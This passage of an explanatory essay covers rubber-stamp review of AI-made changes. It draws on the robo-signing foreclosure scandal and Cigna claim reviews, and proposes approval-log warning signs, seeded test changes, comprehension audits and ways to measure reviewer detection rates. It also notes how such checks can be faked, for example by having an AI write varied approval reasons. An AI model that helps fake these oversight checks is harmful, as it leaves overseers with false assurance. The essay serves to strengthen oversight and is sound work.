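In many US states, a lender that wants to foreclose on a home must go to court with an affidavit, a sworn statement from an employee who knows the facts of the debt. ProPublica reported that Jeffrey Stephan, who signed affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, testified in June 2010 that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, possibly 10,000, and that neither he nor his team verified the information in them. That came to barely a minute per case, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Popik's *Robosigning (Robosigner)*. A Chase employee testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

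The testimony became public because Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer, set out to expose GMAC's process while fighting the foreclosure of a $75,000 house (emptywheel's *How Much More Foreclosure Fraud Is Under Seal?*). Stephan had already admitted in a December 2009 Florida deposition that he signed about 10,000 documents a month (Liddell and Liddell).

Nine months after that deposition, GMAC's parent company, Ally Financial, stopped foreclosures and evictions in 23 states (Marketplace, *"Robo-signing" comes under scrutiny*, 2010). Testimony from employees of JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo raised similar concerns (Congressional Research Service, *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*). ProPublica later found that GMAC was still relying on documents Stephan had signed. In February 2012, five large mortgage companies, including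 Ally, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Its terms required people who sign affidavits to review the records behind them.

### Warning signs in the approval log

In both cases the companies could have seen the problem in their own figures. Cigna even sent its doctors monthly scorecards that showed how fast they cleared PxDx cases, but as a measure of output. The invented hospitals could use the same kind of record as a warning:

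| Sign | Why it matters | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per decision | A 300-word proposal takes over a minute to read | The reviewer approved the same change elsewhere yesterday |
| Nearly everything approved | Some changes are bad | Very few are |
| No edits or questions | Unclear proposals are common | The proposers write well |
| No reasons, or the same reason each time | A reader usually notices something particular | The form doesn't ask for any |
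| Attachments never opened | The fault may be in the settings file | The reviewer tried the change on a test copy |

None of these signs is proof by itself. Stephan spent about a minute on each case, which might have been enough to compare one figure with one record, and only his testimony established that he hadn't made the comparison. Several signs together are much harder to explain away, especially if they appear soon after the workload rises.

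The signs are also easy to fake. A reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave the page open without reading it, and she can have an AI assistant write a different reason for every approval. The hospitals would learn more by keeping the log for occasional checks than by setting a minimum review time.

Hospitals should also check that a refusal stops the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, where a rejected change can still run. A hospital can test this in an afternoon by having a reviewer refuse a harmless change and then trying to install it.

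### Why approving 99% can be right

If 6 of the hospitals' 600 weekly changes are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, only one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without looking. If a reviewer handles 50 changes a week, it would take a long time to tell which of the two they are, since even a perfect reviewer would refuse nothing in about 60% of weeks. Someone who refused one change in a hundred at random would match the perfect reviewer's approval rate while catching only 1% of the bad changes.

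GMAC's defenders could have made the same point. In National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010), the company says that foreclosure starts only after many months of missed payments. Most of the affidavits may well have been true, but that doesn't help a homeowner who faced foreclosure on a false one. The signer was supposed to catch those cases.

The approval rate is more informative where bad changes are common. The sort sends 30 risky changes to full review each week, and more than five of them were assumed to be bad. A reviewer with a 90% detection rate and a 3% false refusal rate would refuse about 19% of the 30. Honest, competent review would approve all 30 in only about one week in 500. If all 30 pass, either the sort has stopped finding the risky changes or the reviewers have stopped reading them.

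### Putting known bad changes in the queue

The direct way to measure reviewers' detection rate is to give them changes already known to be bad. Waiting for enough real ones takes too long. In one of Jarmak's examples, 2% of items are defective, so a sample of 100 contains two defects, and missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Airport security offers a precedent. Threat image projection is software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. It records whether the screener reports the weapon, then reveals that the image was a test. Supervisors get a detection rate for each screener, and screeners see threats far more often than they otherwise would.

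A seeded change is the equivalent for an approval queue, a harmless test item that looks like a bad change. The hospitals could run the test like this:

1. Someone outside the review team rewrites last year's known bad changes so that they fit other clinics.
2. That person gives the hashes of the test items to the software that counts signatures, which will refuse to install them whatever the reviewers decide.
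3. The items enter the queue in the usual format, along with some good changes, because a reviewer who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
4. The reviewer records a reason with each refusal. Refusing a dangerous cancellation rule because of a spelling mistake doesn't count as catching it.
5. The reviewer learns the result soon afterwards.

Reviewers should know that the test exists, but not which items belong to it. Central reviewers are easier to test than local ones. A local reviewer such as the outpatient manager would telephone the eye clinic to ask about an odd proposal, so somebody at the clinic would have to know that it was part of the test.

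Seeded changes test reviewers only on faults that the person writing them can imagine. If the writer and the reviewers share a blind spot, the reviewers can score perfectly and still miss faults of that kind in real changes. Seeded faults that are too obvious also inflate scores, so a second person should judge how hard they are to spot before the reviewers see them.

### How many seeded changes are enough

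Suppose a reviewer's true detection rate is $d$. The chance that she catches all of $n$ unrelated seeded changes is $d^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that her rate is above some level, $n$ must be large enough that a reviewer at exactly that level would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

$$d^n \leq 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln d}$$

For 90%, this gives 28.4, or 29 seeded changes with none missed.

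| Detection rate to be shown | Seeded changes, none missed | For 200 reviewers tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 2,800 |
| 90% | 29 | 5,800 |
| 95% | 59 | 11,800 |
| 99% | 299 | 59,800 |

One miss in 29 supports a catch rate of only about 85%, and a reviewer who misses one needs 46 items in total to show 90%. Even a reviewer who catches 95% of bad changes has only a 23% chance of catching all 29, so a miss doesn't prove that she is careless.

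If each of the 200 hospitals has its own reviewer, reviewing 5,800 seeded changes a year at 48 minutes each would take about 89 hours a week, as much time as the hospitals would spend on all their risk-sorted review. The test would also distort its own results, because people find faults more easily when faults are common. A local reviewer would see 29 seeded changes among 156 real ones, so about one item in six would be bad. For three central reviewers who handle the risky changes, 87 seeded changes would take about three and a half hours a week and make up only a twentieth of what they read.

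A pooled test sends one seeded change to each of 29 reviewers chosen at random from all the hospitals. If they catch all 29, the average detection rate is probably above 90%, but that result applies to a particular hospital only if the reviewers perform alike. Suppose ten of the 200 reviewers approve everything unread and the other 190 never miss a seeded change. There is still about one chance in five that the test includes none of the ten and gives a perfect score.

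Finding reviewers who have stopped reading takes far fewer seeded changes than certifying that reviewers are good. If every hospital gets three seeded changes, 600 in all, a reviewer who approves everything will miss all three, while one who catches 90% of bad changes will miss all three about once in a thousand times. The hospitals could follow up wherever a reviewer misses all three. This would find most of the reviewers who sign off without reading, but it wouldn't show whether the others catch 70% or 95% of bad changes.

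### Asking people to explain what they approved

A reviewer can catch every seeded change and still not understand the update she signs off on. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing understanding through comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an auditor without help from AI. The proposal is for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, where AI systems now write most of the code.

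The auditors choose a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. A contribution may consist of hundreds of separate code changes. Auditors can choose one because it is important, because records suggest that nobody reviewed it, or at random. Bodkin and colleagues want at least some random choices, so that the results show a trend. The number of random audits needed is calculated in the same way as the number of seeded changes. If the staff would fail on 25% of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

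The team learns of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which takes place too soon afterwards for anyone to cram. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts perhaps ninety minutes. Staff may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say if they learned something after the work was finished, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

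| Depth required | What staff must explain |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and why they made the decisions they did |
| Familiarity | The main findings and how they analysed the results |
| Limited | Why the model behaves as it does internally, as far as anyone in the industry knows |

Somebody in the room must have an adequate answer to each important question, but no single person has to know everything. The result is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, work on that contribution stops, as do all releases, including internal ones, of any system that depends on it. These restrictions stay in place during an appeal and end when the auditors verify that the team has filled the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.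 Individuals face no discipline for a failure.

At the invented developer, an auditor might ask why an update widens the range of messages that count as urgent, and what that would do at a hospital that books urgent requests into the next free slot. If nobody could answer, the update would not go ahead, even if it had passed every test.

### Falling review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people were paying less attention. They studied public code from 224 organisations working on AI, comparing early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter they examined had 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests.

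The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI use, much as before. But human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level on those pull requests, and to 36% on those written with AI. Accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of pull requests got the least review. The share of their pull requests that got any human review fell from about half to under 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

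The researchers read the falling comment rate as a sign of reduced attention. It could also mean that reviewers are giving the same total attention to more code. If contributors submit 2.8 times as much code and reviewers write as many comments as before, the rate falls to about 35% of its old level, which is close to what happened. This would fit the software company whose reviewers commented on about three pull requests a month however many arrived. The difference matters little to anyone relying on a sign-off, because each line gets less scrutiny either way. AI tools may also write longer code that needs fewer comments per line, and counting the traces they leave understates their use.

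### What comprehension audits would cost

Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would conduct 22 audits over about three months, which would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one contribution in ten would fail. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the staff's, or roughly 52 hours per audit. Repeating the pilot at each of 200 hospitals would take 230,000 hours, far more than reviewing every change in full. The hospitals could find time for a few full audits of common updates. For local changes, it might be enough to have a ten-minute conversation in which the manager explains from memory what a rule does, which patients it could hurt and how to undo it.

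Bodkin and colleagues answer several objections. They don't require a full explanation of how a large AI model works, because nobody can give one. They prefer auditors that the company doesn't choose, because their auditors would face the same conflicts of interest as other outside evaluators. Rivals may weaken their audits to move faster, and only a legal requirement would fully prevent that. Bodkin and colleagues answer the suggestion that AI could review AI instead by saying that nobody has shown such review to be adequate by itself.

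People can understand a change and still miss its flaw. The engineers who built a faulty update may explain it fluently, including the assumption that turns out to be false. Bodkin and colleagues have no evidence yet that teams that fail an audit produce more dangerous systems. They also admit that a pilot that found no gaps could mean either that staff understood their work or that the audit couldn't tell. Seeded changes measure detection, but only of faults that somebody has already thought of, so the two methods complement each other.

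Expecting an audit may help even if none takes place. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automated advice.

### What a signer needs

When a test shows that a reviewer has stopped reviewing, replacing her helps only if she could have done the job. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that a sign-off is more than a formality only if the signer has adequate evidence, enough time and the power to act on what she finds.

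Suppose two situations leave the same record, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them. On Li and colleagues' account, no reviewer who reads only that record can be right about both, and adding more reviewers of the same record doesn't help. Their example is a reference in a paper's bibliography, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so checking it requires a search outside the paper. The claim "tested on 500 messages, none lost" also reads the same in a proposal whether or not anyone ran the test. The outpatient manager therefore needs a source of evidence other than what the proposer wrote, such as the test system or a clerk who uses the assistant.

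The time a reviewer has for each decision depends on her employer. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, shares an account of a medical director at Cigna who caught errors in the files that nurses sent her. According to the account, Cigna pressed her to work faster or risk losing her job. A reviewer in that position has the formal power to refuse to sign off, but the time she takes to refuse carefully counts against her.

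A reviewer must be able to stop a change after it takes effect, as well as refuse it beforehand. Even if the manager could have rejected a cancellation rule on Monday, she has only partial control over what she approved if she can't switch it off when the first patient complains on Thursday.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, warned in 2019 that when these conditions are missing, a person becomes a "moral crumple zone". They take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Li and colleagues cite her warning, and Bodkin and colleagues treat it as an objection their own audits have to meet, which is one reason they forbid disciplining staff who fail.

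Stephan, whom the press called the robo-signer, partly fits the description. He swore to things he hadn't checked, so he bears some blame. But he didn't choose how many documents his team received, which was 10,000 a month, and dismissing him would have left the next signer with the same workload.

Organisations have less success blaming their software. Li and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this. A company that can't pass responsibility to its software has more reason to put an employee's name on the software's decisions.

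Ben Green argued in a 2022 article that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms make matters worse, because people mostly can't do the job. An agency can adopt a faulty system, point to the person who oversees it, and treat the problem as solved. Responsibility then moves from the officials who chose the system to the clerk who operates it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they rely on it.

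The evidence is mixed on whether a weak check is better than none. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person can therefore make decisions worse where the AI is the better judge. This supports Green's demand for evidence about each job more than it supports a general rule for or against human approval.

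The Cigna case suggests another reply, which is that a requirement for human review can give the people harmed by a faulty system a way to challenge it, even if it can also make the system look respectable, as Green feared. The judge let part of the lawsuit proceed because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). If no rule or contract had promised a human decision, the patients would have had much less to sue over. Whether a requirement helps people in this way depends largely on whether anyone outside can find out how the review works in practice. In this case it took leaked records to start the process, and the patients were still waiting for an answer three years later.

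The hypothetical hospitals could partly address Elish's and Green's concerns by adding a third option, "not reviewed", to the approval form alongside "approve" and "refuse". Reviewers could choose it without penalty. The AI change would then wait until someone had time to review it, or go ahead under the name of the director who decided not to provide that time.
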